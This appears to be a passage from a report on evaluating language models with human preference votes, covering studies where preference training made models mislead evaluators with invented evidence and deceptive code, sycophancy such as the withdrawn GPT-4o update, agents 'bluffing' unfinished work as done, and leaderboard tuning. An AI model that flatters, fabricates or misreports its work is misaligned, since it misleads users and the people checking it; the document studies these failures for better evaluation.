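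The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the second row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained model's answers as the original model's. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

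The evaluators' comments and the answers suggest why the evaluators missed errors. The untrained reading model sometimes started out defending one option but ended up arguing for the other, which was easy to spot. The trained model argued consistently and invented more believable evidence. It once made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tried. One of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem was also wrong, passing 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

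Evaluators had three minutes, but a 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They could search for a few relevant sentences, but they had to take much of the argument on trust. The results therefore apply most to answers that judges can't fully check, which include many long or technical ones.

Evaluators also saw one answer at a time. A side-by-side comparison gives them an extra clue, because if two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the reward for programming tasks only imitated human judgement. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than further training in general, made the answers misleading.

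### A confident style without the knowledge

In 2023, several groups tried to build cheap rivals to ChatGPT by training smaller models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made such imitations for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

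The imitations had copied ChatGPT's manner very closely. GPT-4 classified 57% of the original model's answers and 98% of the imitation's as authoritative in tone. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the larger model's accuracy fell from 20% to 15% after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. One prompt asked how actor-critic methods, a family of machine-learning algorithms, improve on an older method called REINFORCE. The imitation gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

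Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers without expertise or much time can miss factual errors. That is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. They measured accuracy on different prompts from the ones the crowdworkers saw, and some of the crowdworkers' prompts may have needed few facts. Natural Questions, which they used to measure accuracy, also expects short answers in a fixed form, so a model trained to chat could lose marks for format.

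The training also made the imitations stay on task, whereas the original model had often failed to follow instructions. If judges had compared the two, they would probably have preferred the imitations by a wide margin, and with good reason, but the win rate would not have shown that factual knowledge had declined.

#### Citations that don't support the claim

Readers can also take links to sources as a sign of reliability without checking them. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), visitors cast about 12,000 votes comparing answers from models with web search, and answers with more citations tended to win.

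To test whether citation quality mattered, the researchers had a model check the citations in about 800 conversations. The model split each answer into claims and decided whether the cited page supported each claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers then added these counts to the Bradley–Terry formula, as style control does with length and formatting. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so a lead of one unit on the study's scale in either type corresponds to a win rate of about 57% between otherwise evenly matched answers. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, although an effect could easily go undetected in a sample of about 800.

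It seems visitors rarely clicked the links or did not mind what they found. However, the result is only a correlation. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have contained more claims or come from models that people liked for other reasons. Some of the "irrelevant" pages covered related topics, so visitors may have found them useful even though they didn't support the exact claim.

### Evidence that judges reward accuracy

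However, in the largest analysis of the question, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) found that accuracy affected people's choices more than anything else they measured. They studied 115,396 English-language votes from Arena, cast in the summer of 2024 and between April and July 2025.

A model judge, GLM 5.2, gave each of more than 250,000 answers an accuracy score from 0 to 10, because scoring them by hand would have cost too much. A 10 means that every claim the judge could check was correct, a 6 or 7 allows a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means the answer was fundamentally wrong, invented or didn't address a factual question.

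The researchers then gave each answer a value that combines the strength of the model that wrote it, the answer's length, formatting and tone, and a penalty for inaccuracy. If the visitor doesn't reject both answers, the gap between the two values determines each answer's chance of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers estimated the penalty separately for each score and let the weights vary between people and prompts. The penalty averaged 0.29 for a score of 7 and 1.3 for a score of 3. If two answers match in every other respect, an answer that scores 7 therefore beats one that scores 3 in 1 / (1 + e^(0.29 − 1.3)) = 73% of choices. The penalties also show how often a perfect answer beats a less accurate one.

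| Accuracy score of the other answer | Perfect answer's win rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 1 | 95% |

Serious errors greatly reduce an answer's chance of winning, but small ones barely affect it. An answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. One standard deviation of accuracy is 3 points, and at the top of the scale, where most answers are, a difference of that size affects the chance of winning slightly less than one standard deviation of length does.

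The unadjusted votes show a similar pattern. When the two answers had different scores, the more accurate one won 58% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The researchers sorted scores into low (0–3), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). When the answers fell into different groups, the more accurate one won 64% of the time. These pairs made up about half of the total, so the more accurate answer must have won only about 52% of the time when both scores were in the same group.

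#### How far to trust the accuracy scores

A second model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put 81% of answers in the same group as GLM 5.2 did. Of the answers GLM 5.2 had put in the middle group, it kept only 46% there. Random scoring mistakes usually make an effect look smaller, so voters may care more about minor errors than the 57% suggests.

But a model judge can overlook the same errors people do. If an invented detail looks right to both the voter and GLM 5.2, the answer gets a high score, and the analysis can't show that the voter missed anything. The low scores include failures that are easy to see. In one example, a user asked when a certain player came up to bat in a video, and the model pretended to have watched it and gave a time. The user could see that the time was wrong by watching for a few seconds.

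The formula also adds the effects of tone and accuracy separately, so it doesn't test the main finding of Hosking and colleagues, that people are less likely to notice an error in an assertive answer. The two results are therefore compatible.

The estimates suggest that people differ widely in how much they care about accuracy. About 16% of users gave it no weight, though that figure assumes nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, the data fit equally well if 10% of users mildly prefer inaccurate answers. Accuracy also counted for less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tended to win. On those prompts, a perfectly accurate answer beat one scoring 7 for accuracy only 54% of the time.

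### Hedging and its effect on preference

Fradkin and colleagues found that Arena visitors penalized tentative wording only slightly, and the votes don't suggest a general preference for assertive wording. They had a model label answers for "tentative hedging" and "assertive hedging". On average, a tentative answer won 47.5% of the time against an otherwise identical one without the label, and an assertive answer won 48.8%.

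Users' tastes differ widely, which the averages hide. By the study's estimates, about 37% of users prefer a tentative answer and about 45% an assertive one. The labels are also crude, because an answer with one "probably" gets the same yes-or-no label as one with a paragraph of warnings. Hosking and colleagues used a much more extreme cautious instruction, which may be why the resulting answers did so badly.

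#### What hedging does to trust

Other experiments measured whether people believed or relied on an answer, rather than whether they preferred it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues with answers to search questions. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it, but their own answers became more accurate. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on those ratings. People judged the model equally honest and competent either way.

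Including a caveat about doubtful claims helps the person asking, but it could count against the answer in a vote. A judge who has lost confidence in one answer may choose the other, even if the other is equally doubtful and has no caveat.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that in every language tested, people relied too much on answers worded with strong certainty, including wrong ones. Models may also hedge less than people do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and models tried to persuade others to choose particular answers in a quiz, and the people used hedging words about 40% more often. The paper suggests that a confident argument may backfire when the listener already knows the answer is wrong. If so, confident wording should win more votes from judges who can't check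 an answer than from those who can.

#### Hedging in the right places

Hedges are most useful when they appear on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle in which a person described a piece and an AI system picked one out. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and judged whether the system had picked the right piece.

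Participants accepted 78% of wrong moves when they saw only the system's usual message. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece, and an expression of uncertainty on moves they knew were wrong. With these additions, participants accepted only 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of correct ones. But real systems can't reliably detect their own mistakes. When the hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, which predicted its mistakes poorly, participants followed the hedges but didn't make better decisions.

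A win rate could easily fail to reflect a real improvement in hedging. Suppose a new version gives the same answers as the original but adds a warning to the 10% that are wrong. If tentative wording wins 47.5% of comparisons and the unchanged answers split evenly, the overall win rate is 49.75%. The new version is much safer to rely on, but its win rate makes it look the same or very slightly worse.

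#### Refusing instead of guessing

The 599 participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers, even though they rated the made-up answers as less accurate than correct ones. Failing to notice errors therefore does not fully explain why people dislike refusals, the most extreme form of caution.

Participants also rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. A developer who trains a model to decline questions it can't answer should therefore expect to lose votes, at least from judges who don't suffer the consequences of a wrong answer.

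### Which errors cost votes

The findings fit together if judges punish the errors they notice and notice only some of them. The Arena estimates give a rough idea of the proportion. Suppose an answer always loses when the judge notices an error in it, and the vote is otherwise an even split. If judges notice the error in a share s of pairs, a perfect answer wins

s + (1 − s)/2 = 50% + s/2.

A win rate of 57% against answers scored 7 then implies that the error decided 14% of the votes. That share rises to 57% for answers scored 3 and 90% for answers scored 1. This calculation can't separate voters who missed an error from those who noticed it and didn't care. The 14% is also probably too low because the accuracy scores are noisy. Still, it is similar to the result for crowdworkers in the 2023 experiment, who counted about a fifth as many factual errors in ordinary answers as the researchers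 did.

People notice some errors without help. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) were more confident in a model's correct answers than in its wrong ones, regardless of how the researchers displayed the model's uncertainty. An error is easiest to notice when the answer is absurd, contradicts itself or conflicts with something the judge already knows. It is much harder to notice when the claim is plausible and the evidence is elsewhere, such as in a long document or behind a link.

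How easily judges can check an answer depends on the task. Before the preference training, Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 30% of the wrong programs, which they could run, but more than 40% of the wrong answers about passages they had no time to read. Running a program reveals only the errors its tests trigger, though, and after the training the evaluators accepted 48% of the wrong programs. Arena visitors write their own prompts, so they may know the subject or be able to try the answer out. But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to judge the one they get.

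Knowledge and time help judges catch errors only if they use them to check the answers. The evaluators on the programming task knew the language, had ten minutes and earned more for being right, yet they still missed errors that their few simple tests did not reveal. Attention to errors also matters. Hosking and colleagues collected overall ratings from people who had just checked the answers for errors and from others who had not. The first group's ratings followed the errors more closely in almost every category.

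Ordinary users may eventually discover a mistake that a judge missed. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin showing that a model's stated confidence affects whether people believe it, but its observed accuracy has a stronger effect on whether they accept its advice. A judge who votes and moves on to the next pair never observes that accuracy. A version that wins votes by sounding sure could lose users' trust once they act on its answers and find errors.

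Judges miss some errors, so the number they notice can fall while the total rises. Suppose 20% of the original answers contain an error and judges notice 40% of those errors, so they see a mistake in 8% of the original answers. After a change that makes the system more assertive, 30% of its answers contain an error, but judges notice only 20% of those errors, so they see a mistake in 6% of the new answers. If an answer with a noticed error always loses to one without, and all other comparisons split evenly, the new answers win 51% of comparisons even though they are 1.5 times as likely to contain an error.

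## Flattery, and systems tuned to win votes

An answer can also win votes by telling people what they want to hear. Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the facts don't warrant. Calling a business plan sound is sycophantic if the plan will lose the person's savings, but not if it really is sound. An evaluator therefore can't measure sycophancy by counting how often a system agrees with people. Someone has to judge whether each claim deserved agreement, which is hard when the claim concerns a feeling or a moral dispute.

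### How people rate flattering answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. The assistants praised a piece of writing more when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose in a public dataset used for preference training. In a separate test, people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a misconception to a correct one.

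In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how flattering advice affects the people who get it. Their two experiments had 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Those who got flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

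Participants rated the advice they received instead of choosing between two answers, so the experiments don't give a win rate. But an evaluator who collected only the ratings would have concluded that the flattering model was an improvement.

### Agreement in three collections of votes

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people generally prefer answers that validate them. They used three datasets of people's choices among answers. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, visitors voted on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, the choices came from people recruited in five countries to capture a range of values.

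A model judge placed each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. Its decisions about whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples. The last column of the table excludes pairs whose answers were equally agreeable.

| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Win rate of the more agreeable answer |
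|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The researchers call the preference weak, mainly because the two answers were often equally agreeable. But when the answers differed, the 59% win rate was about as high as the 58% that Fradkin and colleagues found for the more accurate of two answers on Arena. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different scales and treated ties differently.

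Much of this preference may be reasonable, since many users' claims are true. The next table shows the preference by type of claim. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
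| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 points | +11.5 points | +3.1 points |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 points | +19.6 points | +3.3 points |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That fits the results from HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, however, the preference was strongest when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, where flattery could do the most harm.

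Arena visitors may want support more than other judges do because the quarrel or decision in the prompt is often their own. But the two answers usually came from different models, and the figures don't adjust for other differences between them, such as length, which may partly explain why the more agreeable answers won. A 2026 paper by Cheng and colleagues examined four collections and, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, also found slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

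Sycophancy can come from user profiles as well as from votes. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. If a system normally has access to such profiles, an evaluator who generates answers without them will miss this effect.

### Flattery, vagueness and jargon

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated flattery by having a model rewrite answers to be more flattering but otherwise as similar as possible. One flattering answer about the benefits of exercise began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The researchers made similar pairs for vagueness, jargon, length and lists. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided the winner.

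People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, so on average flattery neither won nor lost votes. Three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. They also chose vague answers much more often than people did. The four reward models tested did worse than chance at matching the human majority, disagreeing with it on more than half of the pairs for both vagueness and jargon.

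The 50% result seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' experiments, possibly because the people in this study judged answers to someone else's question. The researchers had generated the questions for the flattery test, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", so the answers weren't flattering the judges. The flattery was also blatant, and with only 100 pairs the true rate could be from about 40% to 60%. An evaluator who uses outside judges may therefore underestimate how much flattery appeals to the system's users.

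### How a small preference grows

Preference training can turn people's slight preference into a system's consistent behavior. Suppose people choose the flattering version of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The odds of choosing it are then 55 to 45, or 1.22, which is about e^0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that learns from these choices will therefore score the flattering version about 0.2 higher. If a system generates both versions and returns the one with the higher score, it will return the flattering one every time, even though people choose the plain one in 45% of votes.

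Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, training that fully balances the reward against this penalty makes the chance of each answer proportional to

original chance × e^(reward / β).

A bonus of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e² ≈ 7.4 when β is 0.1. If the original model flattered the user in 10% of its answers, the tuned model would do so in 45%. With β at 0.05, it would do so in 86%.

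Preferences of this size do occur in training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, when only one answer had jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models trained on the full collection favoured jargon much more often than people did in the controlled pairs. This difference is consistent with the reward models exaggerating a small preference, but it could have other causes.

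#### Choosing the best of 20 versions

Selection has a similar effect even without a reward model. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a system, collects 1,000 decisive votes on each against the original, and keeps the version with the highest win rate. On average the versions are no better than the original, but they vary in usefulness and flattery. A difference of one standard deviation in usefulness changes the win rate by 2 points, and the same difference in flattery changes it by 1 point. Chance adds a typical error of 1.6 points.

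If the three sources are independent, their variances add, so the measured win rates have a standard deviation of √(4 + 1 + 2.5) = 2.7 points. The best of 20 will average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, a lead of 5.1 points, or a win rate of 55.1%. Each source contributes to that lead in proportion to its variance.

| Source of the lead | Typical variation | Winner's average lead | Lead in a fresh set of votes |
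|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2 points | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Flattery | 1 point | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Chance | 1.6 points | 1.7 points | 0 |
| Total | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 3.4 points |

Fresh votes remove the part of the lead that came from chance, but not the part that came from flattery. If the developer repeats the process starting from each winner, the flattery accumulates, reaching about 3.4 points after five rounds. Flattery also matters more as useful improvements become harder to find. If the versions' usefulness varied by only half a point, flattery would contribute four times as much to the winner's lead as usefulness.

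### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because it was too sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

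The update had done well in automated tests. OpenAI had also given it to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. That explanation is consistent with how preference training works, but OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that changed only the new reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

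The OpenAI case is evidence about people's preferences, because users in a short test liked a version that the company soon judged to be harmful. It offers little evidence about selective testing, since OpenAI didn't attribute the good results to picking the luckiest of many versions. The thumbs-up ratings and the A/B test both depended on users' approval, so the test was unlikely to reveal a problem that the ratings had helped to cause.

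### Llama 4 on LMArena

Earlier that month, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena. Users who tried the released model were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below it. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

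LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the released version to the site. TechCrunch reported that the released version came 32nd.

The tuning, which made voters like the model more, probably explains most of the drop from second to 32nd place, and luck only a small part. Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the release. If all 27 had been equally good and each had received 2,000 votes without ties, the top scorer would have been rated about 16 Elo points too high on average. In the same period, a 38-point gap elsewhere on the leaderboard contained only nine other models, so 16 points would rarely move a model 30 places.

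The votes for the customised version recorded a real preference, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about the version people could download. They also don't show whether voters were responding to flattery, a livelier tone, longer answers or better content.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised the practice of letting companies publish only their best private result. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, more than any other company, followed by Google with 10. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had entered its own models on the site.

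To measure how much scores vary by chance, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The 95% confidence intervals extended about 21 points either side of each score, so a gap of around 12 points would be typical, and the observed gap of 17 isn't surprising. Because the copies were identical, voters' tastes can't explain the gap, and the experiment is evidence only about selective testing.

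They also entered two versions of a larger model. The two had done about equally well in the company's own tests, but they scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects both luck and some real difference in what voters liked.

#### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes how much a company can gain by testing many versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used a simulation to argue that testing ten versions could add about 100 points, although elsewhere it gives about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, not on data from the site. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as fresh votes arrive. An 11-point lead is a win rate of 51.6%.

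LMArena's estimate is plausible if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents and no ties, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 equally good versions would then score about 14 points too high on average, and ties would reduce that figure.

But fresh votes remove only the luck, so a version that really appeals more to voters keeps its advantage. LMArena regards such an advantage as a substantial improvement in the model. Its earlier statement, quoted by The Decoder, called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people. That view is reasonable when voters reward usefulness, but the GPT-4o update shows that a version can please users and still be worse for them.

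The researchers and LMArena also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. The researchers described it as an undisclosed privilege for a few companies, and found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that large companies test more models because they make more. Both accounts could be true if smaller developers didn't know they could test several versions at once.

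Another disagreement is mostly about definitions. LMArena put open models' share of the site's data at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models that have public weights but are not fully open-source. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure.

#### Training on the site's data

Private testing also gives a company more prompts and votes to train on. When the researchers raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, which uses a model to judge answers to 500 fixed prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited.

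LMArena objected that this test involved no human votes and so doesn't show what would happen on its site. The objection is sound, and model judges can have stronger biases than people. But the experiment does show that a system can get much better at one kind of comparison without improving as much elsewhere.

#### The rules since then

The researchers had asked the site to publish the result of every private test and to limit the number of versions. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, includes neither measure. Developers may still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version. If a model was tested before its release, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes come in.

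A company can also give the public early access to a model on Arena, but it must confirm in writing that this is the model it intends to release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. These rules address luck and mismatches like Maverick's, but they still allow a company to choose whichever version voters like most.

### Arena's business and its other measures

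LMArena, renamed Arena in January 2026, is now a large business. It raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). In June, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the site had more than 10 million monthly visitors and had collected over 82 million votes.

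Arena's revenue had by then reached a rate of $100 million a year. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, explains that the revenue comes from a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed results from Arena's users. Customers pay according to how much they use, so the revenue isn't guaranteed to recur. Some of the companies that Arena ranks are also its customers, which is a potential conflict of interest even if payment never affects a ranking.

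Arena has also begun to measure things other than votes. For a benchmark called BullshitBench, Arena asked more than 80 models questions with nonsensical premises. The share of answers with a clear objection ranged from 2% to 91% across models. This tests unwarranted agreement more directly than a preference vote does, because the evaluator knows in advance that the premise is wrong.

Agent Arena ranks AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software or researching a topic. It assigns models to users' tasks at random and compares the results, without asking anyone to choose between two answers. Arena launched it with the five measures below and updated them in November 2026.

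| Measure | What counts as success | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user marks the task as a success | User's approval |
| Praise or complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints | User's approval |
| Response to corrections | The user accepts the agent's fix | User's approval |
| Recovery from errors | The agent needs few attempts to get a working command after one fails | Computer's response |
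| Invented tools | The agent doesn't try to use a tool that doesn't exist | Computer's response |

The overall score was the average of the five measures, so the three that depended on the user's approval made up 60% of it. An agent that presented unfinished work as complete could still do well on those three if the user didn't notice. Arena found that agents occasionally do this, and calls it "bluffing". The other two measures were harder to influence with flattery, but they tracked only whether the agent handled its tools properly, not whether the finished work was correct.

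## Testing accuracy beside preference

A system can win more votes while its answers become less accurate, so an evaluator who cares about accuracy has to measure it separately. The most informative way is to fact-check the same pairs of answers that judges vote on, which shows how judges voted when only one answer was right.

### Checking the facts in each pair

The first step is to list the checkable claims in each answer. Many answers contain none. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found only 12 responses with factual claims in a sample of 50, and nine of those 12 responses had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most errors. An evaluator who wants to measure accuracy therefore needs prompts that call for facts, or many more pairs.

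Next, people who have not voted on the pairs check each claim against sources, without knowing which answer is new. A plain list of claims is better than the full answers because it hides their tone and layout. Omissions don't appear in the list, so checkers should also write down what a correct answer must include.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, people could mark a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source. The "unsupported" label is useful because failing to find a source doesn't prove a claim false. A claim with a source can still be wrong, since reputable publications sometimes repeat a wrong figure for years.

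Using separate people for the votes and the fact-checks prevents one judgement from influencing the other. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, had clinicians choose between two medical answers and score both for accuracy. In about 5,200 comparisons, the chosen answer scored lower than the other in 2.1% and the same in 36.9%. When the scores differed, clinicians chose the answer they had scored higher 97% of the time. The halo effect may have raised this figure, because the same clinician gave both judgements.

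The paper calls preference a poor proxy for safety, partly because so many votes went to an answer that was no more accurate than its rival. This is weak evidence, because judges have to choose on other grounds when two answers are equally accurate. The paper also notes that the most popular model had serious accuracy failures in 18.4% of ratings, compared with 5.1% for the second most popular. That comparison is weak evidence too, because the models answered different questions.

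Fact-checkers also make mistakes. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 errors that crowdworkers had marked in texts and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, though the crowdworkers had passed a qualifying test. Two people should therefore check each claim independently, with a third to settle disagreements.

Finally, the evaluator needs to decide in advance when an answer counts as right. One option is to require that it contain no error that could mislead the user about what they asked. Reporting the number of errors both per answer and per claim also helps. If an original answer has one error in five claims and the new one has two in twelve, the error rate per claim falls from 20% to 17%, but the user reads two false statements instead of one.

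### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose judges vote on 200 pairs, with no ties allowed, and other people check the facts.

| Which answer is right | Pairs | New answer wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 130 | 85 | 65% |
| Only the new answer | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Only the original | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| All pairs | 200 | 124 | 62% |

The new answers win 62% of comparisons, but accuracy has fallen by (50 − 20) / 200 = 15 percentage points. If both answers were right in 110 of the 130 equal pairs, accuracy fell from 80% to 65%.

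Neither result is likely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate is 55% to 69%. Accuracy differs only in the 70 pairs with exactly one right answer, which split 50 to 20. If accuracy had not changed, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The standard error of the fall in accuracy is √((0.35 − 0.15²) / 200) = 4 points, where 0.35 is the share of pairs with exactly one right answer and 0.15 is the fall, so the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 7 to 23 points.

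The judges paid attention to accuracy. When only one answer was right, it won 43 of 70 votes, or 61%. But they also liked something else about the new answers. When the two answers were equally accurate, the odds of the new one winning were 85 to 45, or 1.9. Those odds rose to 4 when only the new answer was right and fell to 0.85 when only the original was. Being right and being new each roughly doubled an answer's odds, so the two effects almost cancelled out when only the original was right.

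The new version won 65% of the pairs in which both answers were equally accurate and 62% of all pairs, so a 15-point loss in accuracy lowered its win rate by only about three points.

An evaluator could report the result like this: "Judges preferred the new answers in 62% of 200 pairs (95% interval 55% to 69%, no ties allowed). Accuracy fell 15 points, from 80% to 65% (interval 7 to 23 points). Judges chose the new answer in 23 of the 50 pairs where only the original was right." The full table should accompany this summary.

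Combining the two results into one score would hide the problem. Elhassan and colleagues adjusted their ranking by reversing any vote for an answer that the clinician had scored as less accurate or more harmful. In this example, reversing the votes that favored wrong answers over right ones would give the new version 85 + 20 + 0 = 105 wins, or 52.5%, which would still look like a slight improvement.

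### Planting errors to see how many judges catch

Judges may choose a wrong answer because they missed the error or because they didn't mind it. To tell which, an evaluator can plant errors in some answers, ask judges to report any mistakes they find, and count how many of the planted errors they report.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model introduce four kinds of error while changing as little else as possible.

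| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Reversed cause and effect | Inflation made the bank raise rates → the bank's rate rise caused the inflation |
| Missing detail | A command to delete inactive users' accounts → a command that deletes every account |
| Swapped name or number | The right software library → a similar one that can't do the job |
| Reversed logic | Install only if the user is an administrator → install only if the user is not |

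Someone needs to check that each planted error makes the answer wrong. When people checked 64 altered answers to technical questions, they judged 92% to be wrong. For 32 altered creative-writing answers, the figure was only 59%, since changing a character's name in a story rarely makes the story incorrect.

Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording can hide mistakes, so the evaluator should plant errors in new and original answers equally. Other judges should see the same pairs without the planted errors. If an answer wins 60% of comparisons when it is correct and 50% with an error in it, the error lowers its win rate by ten percentage points. The correct copies also show how often judges report errors that aren't there. This matters because a judge who reported an error in every answer would catch all the planted ones. The pairs with planted errors should not count towards the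 main win rate.

An answer with a planted error should be compared with an ordinary competing answer, not with its own correct version. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed a model judge an answer and its altered copy, the judge chose the correct one in 97 to 99% of cases. An error is easier to spot when the two texts are otherwise nearly identical, so this setup overstates how many errors a judge would catch in practice.

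### Giving both answers the same facts

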